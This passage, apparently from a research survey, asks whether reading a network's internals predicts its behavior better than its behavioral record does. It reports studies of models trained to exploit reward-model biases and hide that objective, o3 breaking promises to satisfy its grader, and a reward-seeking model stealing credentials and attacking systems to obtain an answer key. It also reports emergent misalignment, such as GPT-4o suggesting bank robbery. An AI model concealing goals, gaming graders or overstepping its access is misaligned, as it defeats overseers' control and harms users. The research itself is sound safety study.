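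## Whether reading a network's internals has improved predictions

Altering the plans inside Sokoban networks changes their moves, but this does not show that a network's internals predict its behavior in new situations better than its past behavior does. Several groups have come close to testing this. They differ in what they predicted, what evidence they used, and what other forecast they compared theirs with.

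### The maze network's cheese channels

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese near the top right corner. In new mazes, this network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues argued that understanding a system's goals should make its behavior in new settings easier to predict, but they predicted this network's choices without using its goals.

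They used about 5,000 mazes that contained a decision square, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. For each maze they recorded the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and to the decision square, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. On mazes left out of the fitting, its predictions of whether the network would reach the cheese were right 82.4 percent of the time. Always predicting that the network would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4 percent of the time, so using the three distances removed more than a third of the errors.

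This forecast was based only on the network's behavior. The evidence was ample, since each fit used about 4,000 choices that the network had made off-distribution.

The regression also showed that, with the number of steps held constant, the network was more likely to take cheese that was close in a straight line. Turner, who supervised the project, had asked readers about this in advance. The pattern mostly held in more than a dozen other networks, each trained with a different region for the cheese. It fits shard theory better than the idea that the network makes a single evaluation of routes, although a planner that judged path lengths poorly might show the same bias.

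Mini and colleagues also examined the network's activity about halfway through, where it forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that maps roughly onto the maze. They found eleven channels that marked the position of the cheese, and replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze. If the channels affect the network's actions only by recording where the cheese is, activity from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, such a replacement changed the network's most likely action at the decision square in 11 percent of cases. When the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, the replacement changed the action in 40 percent.

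The network therefore uses these channels, mostly for the position of the cheese, though the 11 percent suggests they carry other information too. The 40 percent is not a success rate, because moving the real cheese often would not change the network's next step either.

Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network, in a single channel, also often drew the network toward the matching part of the maze. To measure the effect, the researchers took the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to each step of the direct path to a square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. On a ten-step path, those averages would mean about a 1 percent and a 3 percent chance of walking straight to the square. Putting real cheese there worked better than either edit, so the network must have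 other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

They also recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. For a similar difference that represented the corner, adding had an effect but subtracting did not. If each edit had turned the weight of a goal up or down, like w in the corridor, both directions should have worked. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, which suggests a simpler explanation: the edits change the network's information about the cheese rather than the weight it gives to reaching it.

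The experiment shows that the network partly uses a representation of a goal's location, but not that reading internals improves predictions. To show that, the researchers would have had to study the channels in training mazes, work out how strongly the cheese influences the network relative to the corner, and predict its choices in new mazes. Those predictions would also have had to do better than a behavioral forecast based only on training mazes.

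### Whether an answer will be right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Jing Huang and colleagues compared forecasts of whether a language model's answers to unfamiliar inputs were correct. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

In one of their five tasks, a prompt mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, and the model has to output the name that appears only once. For example, if Anna and Ben are at a store and Ben gives a book to someone, the model should output Anna. Earlier research had found that language models solve this kind of task partly by recording whether the right name came first or second, then copying the name in that position.

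Huang and colleagues first located this record. They searched for directions in the model's activity with a particular property: copying the activity along those directions from one prompt into another changes the answer just as the two-step procedure implies. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, then tests whether the model forms the record properly on a new prompt. Suppose the new prompt uses Chinese names and the right name comes first. The researchers copy the position record from this prompt into a familiar one about Carla and David, which the model normally gets right. If the record means "first," the model should now output "Carla." They repeat this with k familiar prompts and calculate

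score = (number of runs with the output that the procedure implies) / k.

If 19 of 20 runs give the expected name, the score is 0.95. A high score suggests the model has computed the position in its usual way, so its answer to the new prompt is probably right.

Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. With Chinese names, the model's accuracy dropped from 98 to 83 percent. On these prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997, while the best forecast based on the model's confidence (the probability it gave its own output) scored 0.767.

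The ten out-of-distribution tests also included typos, unfamiliar currency symbols and rephrased instructions. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of them, and its average score was 13.84 percent higher than earlier methods' average. Some of those earlier methods also used the network's internals. In a task about whether a price falls within a range, a probe trained on activity at the end of the prompt scored 0.955 on familiar prompts but 0.627 when the currency symbol changed, while counterfactual simulation fell from 0.907 to 0.856. The probe had learned to separate right from wrong answers using whatever worked on familiar prompts, much of which no longer worked with the new symbol.

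Counterfactual simulation is weaker on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. On the ordinary format, it scored 0.785, compared with 0.810 for the model's confidence. Huang and colleagues explain that questions about international law and abstract algebra have little in common except their format. The mechanism they could test covers only how the model chooses an option, so it gives no information about whether the model can do algebra. When they added a fifth option that falsely stated that the answer was A, counterfactual simulation scored 0.810 and confidence scored 0.770. That may be because the extra option interferes with how the model chooses, which the mechanism does cover.

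These are real gains under distribution shift, but the method predicts whether the model's answer will be correct, and it has to run the model on the new input to do so. The comparison also didn't include a forecaster given only a record of which earlier prompts the model got right. Such a forecaster might have noticed, for example, that certain kinds of names cause errors.

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses in producing its answers can reliably predict its behavior, but their results show that not all such features do. Some activity in early layers had strong effects when they copied it between prompts but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes it easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

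*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a later study, tests similar methods on language models that judge whether programs are correct. For one model, Qwen3-Coder, the directions identified through interventions still predicted whether its verdicts were right when the programs were in other programming languages. They scored 0.70 to 0.75, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 for random directions and 0.668 for a probe of all the activity in the layer. Copying activity between inputs did not predict significantly better than reading the same directions with a probe, so the interventions helped by identifying which directions to read. This benefit was limited, because forecasts of the verdicts did not carry over reliably from one set of programming problems to another.

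### Which rule a network will follow

Li and colleagues predicted how whole networks would generalize, without running them on the unfamiliar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules fit the training labels:

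- Counting: o(n) = c(n).
- Nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

Every training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "(()". The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of each symbol but closed a parenthesis before opening it, so they satisfied the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

All the networks were at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings. On the test strings, 66 networks followed the counting rule perfectly, and 28 rejected at least 90 percent, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. The rest were less consistent.

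Those 18 networks cannot have used their first-symbol rule on the training strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. They used it only on unfamiliar strings, so they are real examples of networks that switch mechanisms on unfamiliar inputs, as one might in the corridor. A researcher who correctly worked out how they label familiar strings would have predicted the wrong behavior on new ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training, and that later training suppressed it on familiar strings but did not remove it. All 18 networks had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small and may help to remove such leftovers.

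For most of the other networks, attention heads helped predict whether the network would follow the nesting rule on new strings. A transformer's attention heads determine how much it draws on each earlier symbol. Li and colleagues looked at attention at the end of each string and found heads that separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 percent of the relevant familiar strings. Among networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the rule on new strings. About a third of the networks that mostly followed the rule had no such head.

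The researchers also compared forecasts based on attention with forecasts based only on how they set up each network. The scores in the table give the probability that a forecast ranks a nesting network above a non-nesting one. For the middle column, they fitted the forecasts to 150 networks and tested them on the other 120. For the last column, they held out all the networks with one combination of depth and weight decay and tested the forecasts on those.

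| Forecast based on | New networks, known set-ups | New networks, new set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A forecaster who had already seen how similar networks turned out did better without looking inside the network. When the set-up was unfamiliar, that knowledge barely helped, but examining the network's attention still did. A forecast fitted to the labels a network gave in training could hardly have done as well in either case, because the researchers chose a task on which all the networks gave nearly the same labels. The study shows that internals can reveal a difference that doesn't appear in training behavior, but not how often such differences occur.

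### Features that predict without helping

If only features that a network uses can predict its behavior, removing hierarchical heads should make a network follow the nesting rule less. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. In networks with heads that always favored positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones so far, the change weakened nesting, as expected. Other heads, which they call sign-matching, favored those positions only when closing parentheses also outnumbered opening ones in the whole string. In networks with sign-matching heads, the change strengthened nesting, even though both types of head were about equally good signs of the nesting rule.

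A feature can predict behavior without causing it if the same training produces both. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics studies that link red hair to people's tolerance of painkillers, a link that can be useful even if hair color has no effect on pain. But such a link depends on the population. If a new training method produced the nesting behavior without the attention heads, or the reverse, the forecast would be wrong and nothing in it would show that.

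In the parentheses experiment, the evidence that sign-matching heads suppress nesting comes from sorting heads by what they did on the new strings. But when heads were sorted by what they did on training strings, which is all a forecaster would see, removing either type tended to weaken nesting. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching in training switched to the other preference on new strings. So the clearest examples of features that predict a rule while suppressing it are not quite the features the forecasts used.

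A second experiment challenges the claim more directly. Li and colleagues studied 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. To turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into a question, a network has to move the main auxiliary verb, "does", to the front. A network that learned to move the first auxiliary would move "doesn't" instead. Both rules fit the training sentences. Networks with an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary in training were more likely to use the correct rule later, and this predictor scored 0.76 on networks left out of the fitting. But removing the attention pattern changed their use of the rule by less than one percentage point on average. Other heads may have compensated, so this does not prove that the pattern had no effect. Li and colleagues present the parentheses result as proof that a pattern can work against the behavior it predicts,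 not as a general finding.

This conflicts with Huang and colleagues' findings less than it might seem to. They compared inputs to a single model, and there is little reason to expect a feature that plays no part in the model's answer to stay correlated with whether the answer is right. Li and colleagues compared many networks, so even a side effect of training could help them identify which kind of network each one was.

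Forcing the networks to spread their attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar parentheses strings by only 0.6 percent on average, but it had large effects on new strings. Across networks, the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who intervened only on training strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to find a goal by intervening during training.

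### The same ten decisions, with and without internals

Few studies give both forecasters the same record of behavior. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did so in *Pando* with 720 small language models. They trained each model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the ten features in each case.

The forecaster, itself a language model, wrote down a guess at the rule behind ten of a model's decisions, and a second language model applied that guess to 90 other cases. Some forecasters also received the output of one interpretability tool, a method for analyzing a network's internals, for the same ten decisions. When the models gave no explanations of their decisions, forecasts from the ten decisions alone were 75.0 percent accurate. A tool called relevance patching, which estimates how much each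 feature contributed to a decision, raised this to 79.7 percent. A simpler tool based on the same idea reached 77.9 percent. Four other tools gave no reliable help, with accuracy between 73.3 and 74.9 percent.

Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what the tools measure. More than half of the variation in relevance patching's scores depended on whether a feature belonged to the hidden rule. For the unhelpful tools they analyzed, that share was about 2 percent at most, and many of the scores depended mainly on which feature was being scored. Those tools detected that the model had read the car's color, for example, whether or not color affected the decision. In this study, evidence about what the network used improved predictions, but evidence about what it merely represented did not. The forecaster also had to work out each model's rule without a population of similar models to show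 which patterns go with which rules.

Internals were not always the best extra evidence. Zhong and colleagues trained some of the models to explain their decisions truthfully, and asking those models for reasons gave 81.8 percent accuracy, compared with 79.4 percent for relevance patching. They trained others to give false reasons, and asking those models lowered accuracy to 73.1 percent, while relevance patching reached 78.7 percent.

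A better behavioral forecaster could also have closed much of the gap. One comparison program searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and had them vote on each new case. Without access to internals, it was right 77.1 percent of the time for models without explanations and 78.5 percent for models with false explanations. The second figure is almost the same as that for relevance patching. The program had the advantage of being designed for rules that were all decision trees, which no one would know about an ordinary network. Still, some of the apparent value of internals came from comparing them with a weak behavioral forecaster.

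Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what internals can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2).

Here I is the information, in nats, that the internals provide about a new decision beyond what the case itself, the record of behavior and any explanation already provide. A fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. If I is zero, a forecaster who uses the behavioral record perfectly gains nothing from looking inside the network. But a gain of 5 percentage points requires only 0.005 nats, less than 1 percent of the information in a coin toss, so very little extra information might be enough. The limit applies to the best possible forecasters. A real forecaster may gain more, because a tool can reveal something they missed in the behavioral record.

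The 90 test cases were of the same kind as the ten examples, so the models faced no real distribution shift. The extra evidence helped most when the record was short. When the record had three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching added about 10 points.

Another comparison, *Tri-Info* (2026), does include a shift in conditions. It tests a detector that predicts when a robot controlled by a neural network will fail at a task. The detector used either the network's internal activity or only what an outside observer could record, the robot's actions and joint positions. In familiar conditions, its accuracy was between 0.876 and 0.897 whichever inputs it used. After a shift, it was 0.865 with internal activity and 0.794 without. Supporters of internal evidence would expect this pattern, in which internal activity gives an advantage only after conditions change. However, the detector predicts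 whether a robot will fail, not what it will pursue if it stays competent.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied a question closer to goals in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained language models to follow single values, such as being considerate toward third parties, and measured how this changed the models' adherence to other values. They then tried to predict these changes from the similarity between values. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a correlation of only 0.05 with the changes, while similarity between the models' internal activity on examples of each value, recorded before the training, had a correlation of 0.45. Comparing the same examples with a separate text model predicted the changes much better than comparing descriptions, but less well than comparing activity. Reading the models' activity therefore improved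 on a behavioral baseline, but the predictions were about how further training would change a model, not how a finished agent would behave in a new situation.

### The missing experiment

These studies predicted the correctness of answers, rules for labeling strings, hidden decision trees, robot failures and the side effects of training. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared predictions from agents' internals with predictions from their behavior, using the same goal-pursuing agents in the same new situations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses both kinds of evidence to assess how goal-directed an agent is, rather than to predict what it will do in new situations.

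Brown and Young already have agents, test mazes in which the candidate goals call for different choices, and a working forecast from training history. A useful experiment would also need many agents with each training history instead of one, so that forecasters have to predict differences that the history cannot explain.

The forecasters could have increasing amounts of evidence, so that comparing each with the one before shows what the added evidence is worth.

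| Forecaster | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Base rate | How other agents behaved after the shift |
| Training history | Also what this agent trained on |
| Behavior | Also recordings of this agent in training mazes |
| Internals | Also its activity in those mazes, and the effects of interventions there |
| Stated goal | The same as "Internals," but has to write down a goal and a world model and predict from them alone |

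None of the forecasters could run the agent, or any part of it, in the test mazes, which rules out counterfactual simulation in its present form. The results of Li and colleagues suggest also leaving some kinds of training out of the fitting entirely. Otherwise the history forecaster may look unbeatable for reasons that will not hold for the next kind of agent. *Pando* suggests letting the behavioral forecaster use the best method available, including reasonable assumptions about which goals are likely.

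The recordings should include small behaviors such as hesitation, detours and time spent near each object. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares how well internal activity and past behavior each predict which way a simulated fruit fly will turn next. The comparison is meant to distinguish agents with informative internals from agents whose behavior is just easy to predict. The paper predicts turns rather than goals, but the same comparison would work for a choice between two objects.

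Internals read only in training mazes can be ambiguous in the same way as behavior. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to doctors then also responds to men, and a researcher can't tell from its responses to the training text which of the two it detects. Similarly, if red and the cross shape always appear together in training mazes, a part of the agent that responds to a red cross could be detecting either one. A researcher could resolve this by tracing the part's connections back to the image to see whether it draws on color or shape. If that is impossible in practice, internals may be no less ambiguous than behavior.

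Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, replicable, and predictive. In this experiment, researchers would meet the first and last requirements by submitting their forecasts before anyone runs the tests.

The number of agents tested matters more than the number of mazes. Suppose agents with the same history split evenly between two goals, and each keeps its goal in every maze. A forecaster who can't tell them apart scores 0.69 per agent on the Kullback–Leibler measure, where lower is better. A forecaster who reads the right goal from the internals of 80 percent of agents, and forecasts with 80 percent confidence, scores 0.50 on average. Twenty agents could reveal an advantage of this size, because someone guessing would identify 16 or more of the 20 goals less than 1 percent of the time. Testing one agent in thousands of mazes could not reveal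 it, because a forecaster who guessed that agent's goal would be right in nearly all the mazes or nearly none.

The experiment should also include some agents built to plan toward a readable goal and others built to follow fixed rules. If the researchers cannot identify the goals of the agents built to plan, a poor result on ordinary agents would show only that their tools are weak. Some tests should add unfamiliar obstacles or make the goal worthless, to distinguish agents that pursue a goal from agents that follow rules.

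The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to the dispute about goals. If the "Internals" forecaster beats the behavioral one but the "Stated goal" forecaster does not, reading the internals helps for some reason other than finding a goal, as attention patterns did with the parentheses. If the "Stated goal" forecaster does as well as the "Internals" one, and both beat the behavioral one, the goal explains the advantage. If neither beats a good behavioral forecast, Everitt was right that a forecaster doesn't need the internal goal, at least for agents and shifts like these.

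## What language models trained toward known objectives show

The networks in most of the earlier experiments did one narrow task, such as moving through mazes or labeling strings. A language model has learned a great deal about people, goals and AI training before anyone gives it a task, so findings from those small networks may not apply to it. But because language models learn from text, researchers can instill an objective by describing it in text, then check how much of it an observer can recover.

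### An objective instilled on purpose

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores responses roughly as people would. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it did so. Four teams then investigated it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download.

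They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate and a dislike of health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. They then sampled several responses to each prompt and counted the biases each one exploited. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one response over another, to make the model favor the responses that exploited the most biases. They held out five biases by removing examples in which the model exploited one of them or could have. Finally, they trained the model not to reveal its objective when questioned.

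The researchers tested five of the trained biases and all five held-out ones, with 100 prompts per bias. DPO made the model exploit both groups of biases more, and the concealment training did not undo this.

An observer who fitted a separate tendency to each trained quirk would have predicted chocolate in the recipes but none of the held-out quirks. The goal "do what reward models prefer" covers all the quirks, but it would be hard to infer from them alone, because needless decimal places, movie recommendations and reminders to vote have little in common. An observer who knew about the documents, however, could have fitted this goal to the same behavior and predicted the held-out quirks without looking inside the model.

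The documents also described the held-out biases, which weakens them as a test. The model might have learned to do whatever the documents describe, without aiming to please reward models. To check, Sheshadri and colleagues showed it news articles, one of which revealed a new preference and attributed it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. A model that aims to please reward models should follow the preference more when a reward model holds it. The Llama model did so only slightly, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. In a similar model built on Anthropic's Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

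The researchers also examined the Llama model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it processed the documents about biases. We would expect this if one objective produced all the quirks, but also if the feature simply marked anything learned from those documents. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text. A stronger test would be to suppress the feature and see whether the trained and held-out quirks disappear together.

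The researchers' choice of training method also mattered. When they trained the model to imitate high-scoring responses instead of using DPO, it exploited the held-out biases less than before. They suspect their filter missed some examples in which the model could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't, and that imitating these examples taught it not to exploit those biases. Since an objective can fail to generalize even when researchers spell it out and train for it, one success is weak evidence of how often such objectives arise unintentionally.

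### Finding the quirks without the goal

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get models to describe what they had learned. They fine-tuned (further trained) hundreds of models to have known behaviors, then trained one small set of extra parameters, the adapter, that makes each model report its own behavior. Across 100 general questions, the Llama model reported 16 of its 52 behaviors with the adapter, including one that had been held out, and two without it. It never reported trying to score well with reward models, so anyone relying on its reports would have learned about separate quirks but not their common cause. The adapter may have been poorly suited to finding a common cause, because it had learned from models with only one behavior each to report.

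*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of finding hidden behaviors in 56 models. Each model had one such behavior, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and an AI investigator had ten guesses to identify it. The investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0 percent with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped less. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training in concealment, but they made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples. Shenoy and colleagues later reached 59 percent with their adapter, which was 6 points above the next-best tool in their own comparison but only 1 point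 above the best result in *AuditBench*.

The most successful behavioral tools collected more behavior, in situations the investigator could choose, rather than interpreting a fixed record better. This is good evidence for testing models widely when possible, but it does not show which approach works better when the only behavior forecasters have is from training.

### The same fine-tuning with two motives

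*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer parallel to CoinRun. Models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. They can follow a charter, which has rules about qualifications and whose turn it is, or maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crews. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then fine-tuned both on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and profit always favored the same crew.

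When the two motives called for different crews, the first model followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the second maximized profit 92 percent of the time. Someone who knew about the earlier documents could have predicted this difference, but no one could have predicted it from the fine-tuning examples alone.

That prediction would have failed after the researchers replaced 164 examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and the profit model maximized profit only 46 percent of the time. In conversation, the charter model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so an observer who predicted its choices from its stated principles would have been wrong about most of them.

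Before the change, the charter model kept choosing the charter's crew even when that crew cost much more. After the change, the model was less likely to choose that crew as its price rose. A planner that values both the charter and profit would behave this way, but so would a model that had learned a tendency to pick low prices.

Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. A model that had adopted the charter as its goal should follow all seven. Even when every example favored the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed the two omitted clauses 53 percent of the time, so it had not adopted the whole charter. A model that had never trained on the charter documents followed those clauses 19 percent of the time, so training on the documents helped.

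Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the documents further. In another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it often cited the charter, sometimes word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew. Like a probe that decodes a quantity the network doesn't use, these citations show that the information is present but not that it determines the choice. Most of the results come from a single training run per condition, so they don't show how much the effects vary by chance.

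### Goals that nobody wrote in

Reward-seeking provides better evidence about objectives that arise without anyone instilling them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They asked whether o3 was learning to do what its developers intended or whatever its grader, the automated process that scores its work, would reward. Both lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

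They fine-tuned two copies of each version on documents that gave opposite accounts of the grader. One account said the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and breaking it to finish a task. Late in training, o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

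This resembles outcome devaluation in rats, because the researchers changed the reward the model expected from an action and then checked whether it still took the action. If o3 had only a fixed habit of finishing tasks, its behavior would not have changed this way. Across 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, but its choices changed little when the documents set other parties against each other, so it was not just becoming easier to influence through documents.

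The method identifies a motive from behavior alone, but it requires changing the model's beliefs and testing it again. It also leaves several goals possible. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish between a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least as plausible as reward-seeking but carry different risks. These motives could lead to different behavior when no grader is present.

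Højmark and colleagues therefore measure reward-seeking for a particular range of situations, much as Harris proposed for objectives in general. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) shows why the range matters. The researchers trained a large Anthropic model on 80 tasks where they knew it could cheat. In later simulations with a grader, the model stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, it never made unauthorized attacks. When there was no clear grader and no harmful way to earn a high score, the trained model appeared aligned. A goal fitted to ordinary safety tests would therefore not have predicted the attacks.

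The model's written reasoning during these attacks often showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. Qi and colleagues think auditors will need new methods, possibly including ones that examine a model's internals, but they did not test whether such methods would have predicted the attacks.

### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Training on one subject can also change behavior on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and got similar results with bad advice about health, law and other subjects. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money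 quickly. An observer who fitted "gives bad advice about cars" to the training examples would not have expected this.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, then steered the model with each one to see which affected misbehavior. A "toxic persona" feature, which was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and decreasing it made the fine-tuned models misbehave less. The change in this feature's activity after fine-tuning separated every misaligned model they analyzed from every aligned one.

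One explanation is that GPT-4o learned many personas from its original training text. Some of these personas are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so training the model on bad advice would strengthen them, along with their other behavior.

In one comparison, the toxic persona feature changed before behavior did. The researchers trained models on mixes of correct and incorrect examples and measured misbehavior with 44 questions. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health examples, or 75 percent of the code examples, were incorrect. The feature was clearly more active at 5 percent, when the models still scored zero for misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, which scored zero on the same questions but was more deceptive on other tests.

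These early warnings are useful but limited. The researchers chose the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, and the behavioral test it outperformed was short. At 5 percent, the feature revealed misbehavior that more of the same data would cause, but those models did not go on to show it themselves.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses the first concern by identifying the relevant directions in a model's activity before anyone has trained a misaligned version, and by using random directions as a control. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned responses up to 62 percent of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents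 for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

A model's state before narrow training also helps predict the result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterward. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the same insecure code made some saved versions of a model more misaligned and others slightly safer, so the fine-tuning data alone was not enough to predict both results.

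### Persona vectors as forecasts

In 2025, Chen and colleagues developed a simpler way to track character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as the difference between a model's average internal activity in responses that show a trait and in responses that don't. If two measures of activity average 3 and 1 in answers that flatter the user, and 1 and 2 in answers that don't, the vector is (2, −1). Researchers can watch for movement in that direction, or add or subtract the vector to steer the model.

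Liu and colleagues tested persona vectors in their study of how training a model on one value affects others. They trained four base models on each of 49 values, in two ways, and measured the effects on 66 values. The correlation of 0.45 for internal activity, mentioned earlier, could have been at most about 0.89, because the similarity between two values is the same in both directions but the effects of training are not. For example, training on honesty may increase tact more than training on tact increases honesty.

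They also used persona vectors to predict how well a model would keep to its values under pressure. They trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted a response that violated the set into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models did so more often when the six persona vectors were similar (correlation 0.43). For similarity between written descriptions of the values, the correlation was 0.12 and not statistically significant. The persona vectors therefore helped predict behavior in a new kind of situation from internal activity recorded before training on the values. But the comparison doesn't test whether they predict better than goals fitted to behavior, because the written descriptions contain no behavior.

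### Whether a persona is a goal

The toxic persona feature affects what a model writes, but these experiments don't show that the model uses it to compare outcomes, as it would use an internal goal. A model might recommend robbing a bank because villains in its training text talk that way, without favoring any result of the robbery.

The features also affect different kinds of misbehavior. Steering GPT-4o toward the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering it toward a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) trained some probes to detect harmful behavior and others to detect a model's assessment of itself. Each kind worked across models, but neither could reliably detect what the other was trained to detect. So "the misaligned persona" may be several loosely connected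 things.

Context can determine whether a persona appears. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models on insecure code with an instruction that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The models behaved well without that instruction, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought the misbehavior back. The persona is closer to a shard than to a single goal that applies everywhere, because it makes a group of tendencies more likely in some contexts.

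A persona could still include goals, because a model that imitates a character well might also plan as that character would. Suppose a villain wants to win a user's trust and can best do so by giving sound financial advice. A model pursuing the villain's aims should give it, while a model that has only picked up the villain's manner would probably still give bad advice. The usual tests of emergent misalignment ask for opinions and suggestions, so they rarely distinguish between these possibilities.

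The distinction may not always matter for forecasting. Persona features and the attention patterns in the parentheses experiment were both useful even though no one had identified an evaluation of outcomes.

### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B mazes as text, and the model had to move to a marked goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

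The researchers then added a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model always collected it and reached the goal. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. In these mazes, 75 percent of the model's mistaken moves were toward the key. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one passed through a useless key. The model picked up that key in 67.3 percent of runs, while an agent with no preference between the paths would do so in about half.

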